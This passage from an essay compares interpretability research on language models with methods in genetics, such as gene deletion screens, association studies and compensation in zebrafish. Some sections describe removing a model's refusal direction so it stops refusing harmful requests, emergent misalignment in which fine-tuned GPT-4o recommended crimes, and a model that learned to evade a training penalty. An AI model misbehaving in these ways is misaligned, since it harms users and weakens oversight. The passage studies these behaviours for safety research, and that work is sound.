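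Strong effects were often repeatable. Researchers ran eight separate screens for strains that could not grow on glycerol, which yeast can use only by respiration. On average, 71% of the strains that failed in one screen also failed in at least five of the eight. But when Turco and colleagues compared 164 pairs of nearly identical screens across all the strains, only 30% of the pairs gave closely similar results. We can safely conclude that standard conditions hid the importance of many genes, but the claim that almost every gene matters under some condition is less certain.

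### Effects without explanations

These results suggest that a list of parts is only as informative as the tests researchers apply to it. Tests have not been enough in yeast, though. After thousands of screens, the main yeast database in 2023 still listed 932 genes that make a protein of unknown function (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023, *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?*).

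Turco and colleagues show why a long list of effects can be hard to interpret. Yeast strains that could not make tryptophan, a building block of proteins, or the substance yeast makes it from, were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals. This may be because many of the chemicals interfere with how yeast takes up or uses tryptophan, so strains that can't make their own run short. That explanation is simpler than supposing that the missing genes had hundreds of separate jobs.

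Comparing the effects of deleting different genes is often more useful than studying one gene alone. If two deletions are harmful in the same conditions and harmless in the rest, the genes probably work together. Turco and colleagues used such patterns to predict what two uncharacterised genes do, then confirmed the predictions in experiments.

Progress on the remaining genes has been slow. In 2007 two researchers extrapolated that biologists would have an almost complete list of yeast gene functions by about 2020. Tantoso and colleagues now expect that to take another 50 years. They found that about 300 yeast genes a year first appeared in the literature in the late 1990s, but only about 30 a year have recently. Some decline was inevitable, since 90% of the genes have now appeared at least once, so the number of genes still unexplained is better evidence of a slowdown. In fission yeast,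 a distant relative, Wood and colleagues counted 676 genes of unknown role in 2018, and *PomBase in 2026* still lists 616.

This is partly because of what researchers choose to study. About 235 yeast genes, fewer than 4%, account for roughly 45% of the literature. Wood and colleagues note that funders and reviewers tend to avoid genes with no known connection to anything, because a project on one of them may find nothing important. Genes found in a screen don't have this problem, because mutating each one is already known to cause a defect.

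### A cell with few genes to spare

Biologists have also tried to remove the genes that seem to do nothing. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute started with a bacterium whose synthetic genome had 901 genes. They disrupted genes at random to see which ones the bacterium could live without, then designed smaller genomes. In 2016 they announced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes and divides about every three hours, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

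The team had a complete list of this cell's genes and had shown that almost all of them were necessary for reasonable growth, but they could not assign a specific function to 149 of them, nearly a third. For 79 of the 149, they could not name even a broad category, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell*.

Some biologists thought the figure overstated how much was unknown. The team had relied heavily on comparing the genes' sequences with known ones, but *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* argues that an unfamiliar sequence can perform a familiar function. Danchin and Fang (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, worked as an engineer would, asking what a cell has to do and looking for genes that might do it. Such work led researchers to functions they had overlooked, such as disposing of damaged proteins and of toxic substances that a cell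 makes by mistake.

How many of the 149 genes now have a function depends on what counts as an assignment. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* reports presumed functions for 66, all from computer analysis. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) say that researchers have since made assignments for several dozen of the most obscure genes. The team found informative similarities for 16 of the 56 genes that still had no useful description, by comparing sequences and the protein shapes predicted by the AI system AlphaFold.

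Many of these are only leads. One gene may make the protein that brings a certain sugar into the cell, which has the genes to digest that sugar but had no known way to take it in. Several other proteins resemble enzymes but lack the parts that make those enzymes work, so the resemblance does not explain why the cell needs them. Mushegian and colleagues say experiments will have to determine what the proteins do.

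They also warn that a gene may seem essential only because disrupting it disturbs neighbouring genes on the chromosome that the cell needs. Another gene resembles an antitoxin, which keeps a poisonous protein in check. Losing it would plausibly kill the original bacterium by releasing the toxin. But the minimal cell lacks the toxin gene and still grows worse without the antitoxin, so the antitoxin may have another function.

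### What the labels on features and neurons leave out

Researchers usually label a feature in a feature dictionary by reading the texts that activate it most. The nearest equivalent to a feature's activation in genetics is gene expression, the amount of messenger RNA that a cell makes from a gene. Expression shows when a gene is active, so a cell might seem to need the genes whose expression it increases in a given situation.

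Giaever and colleagues compared their deletion results with earlier measurements of gene expression. Of the genes that became significantly more active when yeast grew on galactose, fewer than 7% were also needed for the best growth there. The figure was 3% in alkaline conditions, 0.88% in high salt and 0.34% in high concentrations of sorbitol, a sugar alcohol. Many genes that yeast did need had not become more active. Giaever and colleagues suggest that a stressed cell may turn on many genes, only a few of which help with that stress.

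A feature that is active whenever a model deceives someone may likewise contribute nothing to the deception, and the model may rely on a different feature to deceive that is just as active when the model is honest. The comparison has limits, because a gene can be useful in ways that do not affect growth. Activity may also be a better guide to a feature's importance in a network, where later layers use the activations directly. But researchers have to test this for each feature, and labelling a feature from the texts that activate it does not test it.

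Some recent work on neurons goes further. Tigges and colleagues tested their descriptions with ablation, and Shone and Dunlap interpreted their "John" neuron by looking at what it adds to the output.

Testing how well a model predicts ordinary text resembles growing yeast on a rich medium. In such a test, a neuron that matters only when the model is deciding whether to accept a shutdown could look dispensable. To find it, researchers would need to ablate each component, measure the effects on many kinds of task, and compare the patterns, as Turco and colleagues did with genes.

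Deleting components one at a time is easier in a model than in an animal, because researchers can undo an ablation immediately and don't have to breed anything. But ablating 100,000 features one at a time on 1,000 tasks would take 100 million runs, even with one prompt per task. Researchers would also have to choose the tasks, and a feature that matters only in a situation they left out would seem to do nothing.

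## Whether a behaviour has few internal causes or many

A component can also seem to do nothing because its effect is too small to notice. If a few internal variables cause a behaviour, researchers who start from that behaviour can find them and explain most of it. If thousands of variables each contribute a little, the same search will find only those with the largest effects, and changing any one of them will hardly affect what the model does.

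Nanda and colleagues assume that some understandable structure drives the main features of a model's behaviour, so they are betting that a behaviour has few internal causes. Anyone who expects many causes has more reason to describe all the parts and work out how they combine. Geneticists have found both kinds of trait, and starting from the trait worked much better when it had few genetic causes.

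### Why family mapping failed for common traits

Family mapping worked for Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis because faults in a single gene cause each disease, so affected relatives usually share the markers near that gene. Suppose instead that 1,000 variants each slightly raise the risk of a disease. Two affected cousins may carry largely different sets of these variants, so no marker is reliably inherited with the disease.

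The statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1918 that many genes with small effects would together produce a smooth range of values, as in human height. For the rest of the century, nobody knew how many genes were involved in practice. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, recall that human geneticists expected a handful of genes with moderate effects, and ran many mapping studies that were far too small. In a 1999 analysis of siblings with autism, researchers found no significant marker and concluded that at least 15 genes must be involved, which seemed strikingly high at the time. Other researchers tested only the genes they guessed were likely to matter, which led to many false findings.

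### How an association study works

In a genome-wide association study, researchers examine places where a single letter of DNA commonly differs between people. To study height, they count how many copies of one version of the letter each person has (0, 1 or 2) and check whether people with more copies are taller on average. They repeat this at a million or more of these places. They don't need data from families or a prior guess about which gene is involved. The first such study, of the eye disease age-related macular degeneration, appeared in 2005, according to *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues, 2024).

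People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant that passes the test may only be close to the one that has the effect. Most of these variants also lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins. They probably affect how active a gene is, and that gene may not be the nearest one. For example, some variants associated with obesity lie within the gene *FTO* but influence a more distant gene, *IRX3*.

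Testing 1.4 million variants at the 5% threshold common in other sciences would give about 70,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore accept an association only if chance would produce one at least as strong in fewer than 1 in 20 million tests (*p* < 5 × 10⁻⁸).

This strict threshold makes small effects hard to find. Let *q* be the share of the variance in a trait, a measure of how widely people differ, that one variant explains. In a study of *N* people, the test statistic for that variant averages about √(*Nq*) and varies around this average with a standard deviation of 1. This is the approximation used in *Polygenic power calculator*, in slightly different notation. To pass the threshold, the statistic has to reach 5.45. For an 80% chance of that, its average must be 0.84 higher still:

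√(*Nq*) ≈ 5.45 + 0.84 = 6.29, so *N* ≈ 40/*q*

A study would need only 800 people to detect a variant that explained 5% of the variance. If 1,000 equal variants together explained half the variance, each would explain 0.05%, and the study would need 80,000 people. With 10,000 equal variants, it would need 800,000. With only 80,000 people, researchers could expect to find about three of those 10,000 variants, and might wrongly conclude that the trait had three main causes.

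Real studies follow a similar pattern. Subirana-Granés and colleagues report that a study of about 110,000 people found three regions of the genome linked to insomnia, while one of more than a million people found 202.

### Twelve thousand variants for height

Height suits association studies because it is highly heritable and easy to measure. Even so, the first three studies of height, with more than 50,000 people between them, found only 54 regions of the genome, which explained about 5% of the variation (*Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*).

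The largest study so far, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), used data from 5.4 million people. The team also reanalysed earlier studies and parts of its own data to see how the number of discoveries grew. All the rows below except the last cover people of mainly European ancestry.

| People (maximum) | Variants found | Share of the genome in the associated regions |
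|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5.3 million (all ancestries) | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The 12,111 variants explain about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and 10–20% among people of other ancestries. If they all had equal effects, a study would need about 1.2 million people to find most of them, by the formula above. Many have effects smaller than an equal share, which is why the number of variants found kept rising.

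The new variants tended to fall near ones that smaller studies had found. In people of European ancestry, the associated regions now account for essentially all the variation in height that common variants can explain. Data from about 250,000 people had already been enough to identify the broad groups of genes that matter for height, although most of the individual variants were still unknown. The variants cluster near genes known to cause disorders of skeletal growth, and 25 of them lie close together beside a gene called *ACAN*.

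Yengo and colleagues still call it a key bottleneck to work out which genes are responsible and how they act. Other traits may need even larger studies. If the proportions in earlier predictions hold, a similar map would take about 35 million people for schizophrenia and 50 million for body-mass index.

### If nearly every active gene contributes

Boyle and colleagues had estimated from a smaller study that more than 100,000 variants affect height. The typical common variant was associated with a difference of only 0.14 mm. Effects this small can add up. If 100,000 variants each changed height by 0.15 mm, and the version of each that increases height became half a percentage point more common, average height would rise by 15 cm. Training might change a model's behaviour in the same way, by slightly adjusting a great many weights, none of which would stand out in an ablation study.

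Boyle and colleagues were also struck by how weakly the variants were linked to particular biological functions. In schizophrenia, genes with roles in the nervous system contributed somewhat more than their share. But the largest contribution came from genes whose proteins bind to other proteins, simply because that category was the largest, and a researcher can learn almost nothing about the disease from it.

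They proposed an explanation called the omnigenic model. A limited number of core genes affect a trait directly. Genes in a cell also regulate one another through a dense network, so almost any gene that is active in the relevant tissue is only a few steps from a core gene and has a slight effect on it. These peripheral genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more. At 100 to 1, if each contributed a twentieth as much variance as a core gene, together they would account for five-sixths of the total. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) developed this into a formal model in which weak indirect effects drive most of the heritable variation.

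If they are right, a complete list of the genes that affect schizophrenia would look much like a list of the genes active in the brain. It could help doctors predict who is at risk, but it would explain little about how the disease works.

Some geneticists were unimpressed. In *Challenges in understanding common disease*, Visscher (2017) said that his field had long known that common traits have a great many genetic causes, and that this does not prevent effective treatment. Many variants affect cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, yet statins reduce both by blocking one enzyme.

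Yengo and colleagues' results also count against the broadest version of the model. Boyle and colleagues had estimated that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain variants that affect height, but the later study accounted for nearly all the effect of common variants with about a fifth of the genome. Subirana-Granés and colleagues take this as a sign that not all genes play a role. That seems right, but a fifth of the genome, divided into 7,209 regions, could still include thousands of genes that affect height, and a list of them would not explain much more than a list of every gene.

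Critics also find the division into core and peripheral genes too simple and hard to apply. Boyle and colleagues had acknowledged that the difference might be one of degree, and that some diseases may have no core genes. A later test, *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, supports several of the model's central assumptions, including widespread effects of peripheral genes on core ones, but leaves the size of those effects to future work. Even a simple trait can have many causes. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* found that the level of urate, a single substance, can depend on a huge number of variants.

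Association studies can miss core genes as well as find too many peripheral ones. Subirana-Granés and colleagues describe a CRISPR screen of liver cells for genes that regulate fats. The screen identified *DGAT2* and *ACACA*, but natural differences in the predicted activity of these genes had no strong association with cholesterol or related traits in people. An important gene can vary too little between people for an association study to detect it. Interpretability researchers who contrast prompts face the same limit, because they can only find variables that differ between the prompts. They can find other variables through ablation and steering.

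### One direction for refusal, then several

Refusal provided early evidence that a single variable could control an important behaviour in a language model. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a direction from harmful and harmless instructions, in the same way that Chen and colleagues later computed persona vectors. They then removed it from a chat model's activations at every layer and every position in the text:

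*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*)*r*

Here *r* is the direction, scaled to length 1. This operation removes however much of the direction is present, whereas steering subtracts a fixed amount. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but without the direction they largely lost the ability to refuse. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless instructions.

However, the refusal direction is a pattern across thousands of activations rather than a single component, and many parts of the model may help produce it. Geneticists can add up a person's 12,111 height variants, weighted by their effects, to get a single score, but that doesn't mean height has one cause. The refusal direction is better evidence of a single cause than such a score, because changing the direction changes the behaviour. That suggests later parts of the model respond to it as one signal, whatever produces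 it.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in many languages, summarises two later findings that make the picture more complicated. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for refusing from one for recognising harm. A model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) stops it from refusing.

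The original work also concentrated on harmful requests, but models decline other requests too, such as those that leave out necessary information, ask for something the model cannot do, or treat the model as though it had a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one model, the directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

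Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect. Stronger steering made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. At the strengths that Joad and colleagues tabulate, most directions made a model refuse over 90% of each. Differences between directions would be hard to see in a model that refuses nearly everything, but the team found a similar pattern at lower strengths. The style of the refusal varied more. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

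When the team ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused about 30–50% of the requests they had other reasons to decline. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal worked much better, turning 70–87% of refusals into compliance. The team used sparse autoencoders to find a possible explanation. The 11 kinds shared a small core of features, and each also used others from a long tail that affected its style or subject.

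This resembles the omnigenic model in outline, but there the peripheral genes account for most of the variation in the trait, whereas the shared core in refusal seems to mostly determine whether the language model refuses. That makes a search from behaviour more promising. Refusal may still have hidden causes. Joad and colleagues cite work by Prakash and colleagues on "hydra" features, which stay inactive until researchers suppress earlier ones, much like backup genes.

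### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

Refusal may be an easy case, because developers deliberately train models to refuse. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is unintended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

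Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice in fields including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When they asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme.

To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They compared each feature's average activation on 44 test questions before and after the fine-tuning, and selected 1,000 features whose activation had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these, at strengths that left no more than 10% of its answers incoherent, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned.

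The strongest feature normally responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its average activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the team's main experiments. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

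The team proposes that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Training can easily make bad advice more likely by strengthening a bad character, but this also makes the character's other habits more likely. This would explain how such narrow training could have broad effects.

The team chose these ten features out of 2.1 million because they were the strongest, so their small number does not show that the behaviour has few causes. How much the other candidates contribute is still unknown, just as the early height studies did not show how many variants they had missed. The ten also have different effects. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mix of misbehaviour, which no single feature reproduced.

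The experiment's design also made it more likely that the behaviour would have few causes. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, and the team says it was reasonable to expect the misaligned features to be among the most prominent changes. A behaviour produced this way is more like a single-gene disease than like height, which many genes influence. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training could have many more causes.

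Follow-up work has found similar features in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with downloadable weights. Steering with a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, or return a misaligned model almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

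But blocking a feature or direction during training does not always prevent the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two attempts that failed. In one, researchers penalised the model for using misalignment features, but by the second pass through the data it had learned to get around the penalty. In the other, the model came to represent the trait along different directions. The paper's own method, which completely removes the relevant set of directions, still worked after a second pass. So a single direction can be enough to control a trained model even when training could have produced the same behaviour by another route.

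*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers the rival explanation that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct, instead of just strengthening a bad one. The paper proposes repeating the harmful training while also training the model to keep answering questionnaires as each character would have before. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters remained distinct, the damage would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

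### How to count the causes of a behaviour

Researchers could begin with something like an association study, using prompts in place of people. They would record how strongly the model shows the behaviour on each prompt and test every feature for an association with it. With 2.1 million features, they would need a threshold about as strict as the one geneticists use, so the same formula roughly applies. Detecting a feature that explained 1% of the variance between prompts would take about 4,000 independent prompts, and detecting one that explained 0.005% would take 800,000. Collecting prompts is much easier than recruiting people, but the study would still only identify candidate causes.

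Researchers would next rank the candidates on one set of prompts and, on another set, ablate the top one, ten, hundred and thousand in turn. If ablating the top ten removed nearly all of the behaviour and ablating the rest of the top thousand made little further difference, the behaviour would have few causes at that level of description. A slow, steady decline would suggest many. Researchers would also need to ablate random sets of the same sizes to check for general damage to the model.

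Boyle and colleagues suggest a stricter definition of core genes that would work well for models. Once the state of all the core genes is known, the state of the peripheral genes should make no further difference to the trait. Geneticists can't set the activity of every gene in a person, but interpretability researchers can copy activations from one run of a model to another. They could keep the proposed core features as they were when the model refused and replace everything else at the same layer with activations from a run in which it complied. If the core is complete, the model should still refuse. This test is close to the causal scrubbing that Gao recommends.

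The prompts would have to cover every known form of the behaviour. If Joad and colleagues had tested only harmful requests, they could have found the direction for safety refusals and wrongly concluded that it causes refusal in general. Deception probably takes at least as many forms, and a feature that accounts for nearly all of a model's lies about its own actions might have no role when the model flatters a user.

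## Dead ends and false findings on each side

Supporters of both strategies worry about findings that look convincing but are wrong, and they disagree about which starting point produces more of them. Gao warns that researchers who gather scattered clues about a behaviour can easily arrive at a misleading explanation. Nanda and colleagues don't trust a feature with a plausible label until someone has used the feature to change what a model does. Geneticists have made such mistakes from both starting points, and some of their checks also misled them.

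### Genes that seemed likely to cause depression

Genetic differences account for roughly 37% of the variation in people's risk of depression, according to twin studies. Before geneticists could scan whole genomes cheaply, they picked candidate genes, which their theories of depression suggested might be involved, and compared variants of those genes in people with and without the illness. The favourite was *SLC6A4*, which codes for the protein that carries serotonin back into nerve cells. Many antidepressants block this protein, and a stretch of DNA that helps control the gene comes in a long and a short version.

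Early studies reported promising associations, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In the early 2000s a paper reported that stressful events were more strongly associated with depression in people who had the short version, so studies that ignored stress might have missed the effect. By 2018 other publications had cited it more than 8,000 times. Other researchers suggested that they had chosen the right genes but the wrong variants. *The Genetics of Major Depression* reports that a search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 articles on genetic association and depression, and that researchers had tested almost 200 genes. When researchers pooled the studies of 26 of these genes, seven still looked significant.

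In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 18 candidate genes for depression, each the subject of at least ten earlier studies, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They registered their analyses in advance and tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of hardship. One variant had a tiny effect that passed their lenient threshold, and no variant interacted convincingly with hardship. One gene stood out in one sample but not in another. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes.

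Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. Border and colleagues therefore simulated much worse data. They found that even with half of the diagnoses decided by coin toss, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for the earlier, smaller studies to detect. Their actual data were also good enough to show that childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 65%.

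The mistake lasted partly because the studies were small and journals favoured positive results. A review of 103 studies of genes and environment from 2000 to 2009 found a median sample of 345 people, far too few to detect the small effects typical of common traits. Of the first reports of an interaction, 96% were statistically significant, compared with 27% of replication attempts. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* found no significant associations for genes in another signalling system, and supports the move away from candidate genes. But claims about candidate genes still circulate. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, covers reports that exercise matters more for people with certain variants, and describes them as often biologically plausible but statistically unlikely to hold up.

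Interpretability researchers would make a similar mistake if they trusted a feature's label without testing it. A plausible explanation is easy to find for a single part, and Cammarata's new reading of the cat-and-car neuron shows that the same part can have more than one. But researchers can test a label within hours by ablating the feature, whereas geneticists could not switch off *SLC6A4* in people to see whether depression became less common.

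The pairing is also inexact because candidate-gene researchers had already chosen both a trait and a part. Their error was to guess which parts were linked to the trait and test only those. Studies that tested variants across the whole genome did much to expose this error. The episode is therefore strong evidence against picking a few attractive components, but it gives some support to cataloguing all of them.

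### A marker that seemed to track bipolar disorder

Geneticists who started from a trait made an equally prominent mistake. After Gusella and colleagues linked Huntington's disease to chromosome 4, psychiatric geneticists hoped to do the same for mental illness by studying large families with many affected members. In 1987 Janice Egeland and colleagues reported that markers on chromosome 11 were linked to bipolar disorder in an Old Order Amish family.

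Geneticists judge linkage by the LOD score, which measures how much more probable a family's pattern of illness and markers is if the marker lies near the responsible gene than if the two are unrelated. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities. By custom, a score of 3, or odds of 1,000 to 1, counts as evidence of linkage.

In a simplified example, suppose that a marker matches the illness in all 12 informative relatives. If the two were unrelated, each relative would have an even chance of matching. If they were always inherited together, the match would be certain:

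LOD = log₁₀(1 / (½)¹²) ≈ 3.6

Now suppose that doctors change two of the diagnoses, so only ten relatives match. The best remaining explanation is a gene some distance away, which is separated from the marker one time in six:

LOD = log₁₀((⅙)²(⅚)¹⁰ / (½)¹²) ≈ 1.3

Two diagnoses have reduced the odds from about 4,000:1 to about 18:1. Real analyses also allow for people who carry a risky variant and stay well, so each diagnosis changes the odds less.

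Something similar happened to the Amish result. In 1989 Kelsoe, Ginns and colleagues, in *Re-evaluation of the linkage relationship between chromosome 11p loci and the gene*, added several relatives to the family tree and changed two people's clinical status. The evidence for linkage became much weaker. Egeland co-wrote the reanalysis.

Studies of other families had already failed to confirm the link. *Absence of linkage between chromosome 11p15 markers and manic-depressive illness* later reported no linkage in a four-generation Belgian family either, using the same markers, diagnostic criteria and genetic assumptions. *A genome-wide search for chromosomal loci linked to bipolar affective disorder* then pointed to regions on chromosomes 6, 13 and 15 in the Old Order Amish. It took this as a sign that several genes contribute, although most earlier linkage studies had assumed a single major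 one.

Behaviour-first researchers also depend on judgements about which cases show the behaviour. To make persona vectors, for example, Chen and colleagues had a language model score the answers for each trait. If a vector comes from only a few prompts, changing some of those scores or adding new prompts could change its direction. Researchers can also assume a behaviour has fewer causes than it does. Anyone who took the first refusal direction to explain every kind of refusal would have made this mistake.

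But that direction did control refusal of harmful requests, whereas the chromosome 11 markers turned out to have no reliable connection with the illness. A linkage study can only show which things occur together, but steering tests whether a direction changes behaviour. Researchers can also write fresh prompts in minutes, while geneticists have to find another family or wait for relatives to fall ill. If behaviour-first researchers check their findings, they should be able to catch this kind of error much faster.

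### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some checks are too easy to pass. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the scenes, because it had tested a great many places without correcting for chance matches.

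*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same sort of mistake with BERT, an early language model. The researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether its activations correlated with the sentiment of each review, positive or negative. Several patterns passed the usual 5% significance threshold. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these, but a probe trained on the activations could also predict the sentiment with some accuracy.

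The probe succeeds because even a random network turns different words into different activations. The probe can therefore learn that the activations for "dreadful" usually accompany a bad review without learning anything about how the network processes reviews.

Other methods have the same weakness. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised networks, and have found plausible circuits in random networks too. A behaviour-first researcher could mistake what the probe learned for what the model learned, and a component-first researcher could catalogue features that training did not produce.

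The obvious control is to run the same method on copies of the network with random weights and see whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. If it beats all *B* random copies, the probability of that happening by chance is

*p* = 1/(*B* + 1)

With 20 copies, this is 1/21, or just under 5%. Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the model, depending on which rival explanation they want to rule out. Several of these controls need at most one extra run. Geneticists have no close equivalent, because an organism with a random genome would not live.

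*Dead Salmons* calls this a low bar, because even a trained network may not have a single correct explanation. Suppose a model can complete a task through either of two pathways. If two researchers each keep a different pathway, both circuits will pass the test for sufficiency, and each researcher may believe they have found the mechanism. Exhaustive studies of small networks have found many incompatible circuits, even among those that were both faithful and as small as possible. More varied interventions can rule some of them out. When more than one explanation survives, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

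### Fish that lacked a gene and looked normal

Redundancy caused a long dispute in genetics over which way of disabling a gene to trust. From the early 2000s, zebrafish researchers relied on morpholinos, synthetic molecules that they injected into one-cell embryos. A morpholino sticks to the messenger RNA of a chosen gene and prevents the cell from using it properly. The gene stays intact, so this is a knockdown rather than a knockout. Researchers trusted morpholinos because they reproduced the defects of well-known mutants.

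Gene-editing tools later made it easy to create true mutants. *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (Kok, Shin and colleagues, 2015) compared the two approaches for more than 20 genes. About 80% of the defects that morpholinos caused did not appear in the mutants. *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype* notes similar mismatches between RNA interference and knockouts in cultured cells.

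Morpholinos therefore seemed to damage embryos by interfering with something other than their target. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, had already concluded this about their own earlier work. They had used morpholinos to study a gene called *pak4*, and their result had passed a rescue experiment, in which researchers supply working RNA for the gene and check whether the defect goes away. But when they disabled the gene itself, the fish looked normal and were fertile.

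But a mutant may look normal for another reason. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, also from 2015, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues studied *egfl7*, a gene involved in building blood vessels. Embryos with a morpholino against it had severe vessel defects, but mutants developed normally except for a brain haemorrhage in fewer than 5% of them.

Rossi and colleagues reasoned that if the morpholino was harming embryos by some route other than blocking *egfl7*, it should harm mutants just as much. They injected the offspring of parents that each carried one damaged copy of the gene, so about a quarter should have been mutants. Only 3 of the 32 embryos with damaged vessels were mutants, rather than the expected 8. At half the dose, only 1 of 42 was. Eight of ten injected embryos that looked normal were mutants. So at these doses the morpholino did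 most of its damage by blocking *egfl7*, and something was protecting fish that had never had a working copy.

Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a, which shares an important section with the missing protein, differed significantly, and the mutants had over five times as much of it. Embryos with the morpholino had no such increase. When the researchers gave those embryos RNA for Emilin proteins, many developed normal circulation. The mutants had apparently compensated for the lost gene by making more of the related proteins.

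El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced this compensation to the cell's destruction of faulty messenger RNA, which many mutant genes produce. The destruction somehow increases the activity of genes with similar sequences. When the researchers disabled part of the machinery that destroys faulty RNA, the compensation disappeared. When they injected normal embryos with RNA that breaks down quickly, related genes became more active even though the embryos had lost no gene function.

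They then made mutants that produced no messenger RNA from the gene, so there was none to destroy. These fish had the defects that were masked in other mutants. Fish with the entire *egfl7* gene deleted had pronounced blood vessel defects, much as the morpholino experiments had suggested.

The original verdict against morpholinos was therefore too simple. For *egfl7*, the first mutant was misleading, and the knockdown better showed what the gene does. This doesn't vindicate most of the other knockdowns. *Guidelines for morpholino use in zebrafish* (Stainier, Raz and colleagues, 2017) lists compensation as one of four possible reasons for a mismatch between knockdown and mutant. The other three are that the morpholino hit something else, that the mutation left the gene partly working, and that the embryo survived on RNA from its mother, which a morpholino can also block.

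Compensation also varies. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* found it in human cells that were beginning to turn into neurons, but not at a later stage. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes compensation in mice that the destruction of faulty RNA does not explain. Nobody can tell from these examples how many of the mismatches Kok and colleagues found were due to compensation, so researchers have to test each gene.

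### Language models that make up for a missing part

Networks can compensate too, which is one reason Nanda and colleagues doubt full reverse engineering. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in one small circuit. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated. This surprised them because the model had been trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might encourage it to develop backups.

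Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual attention heads on a broad sample of ordinary text. A model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct word, leaving aside any help it gives to later components. If nothing compensates for an ablated head, the score should fall by about that amount. Rushing and Nanda define

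self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

They found self-repair in many later heads, across several families and sizes of model. It was usually incomplete and varied too much between words for any simple rule to describe it. Sometimes ablating a useful head even made the correct answer more likely. An average over many prompts can therefore hide what happens on any one of them.

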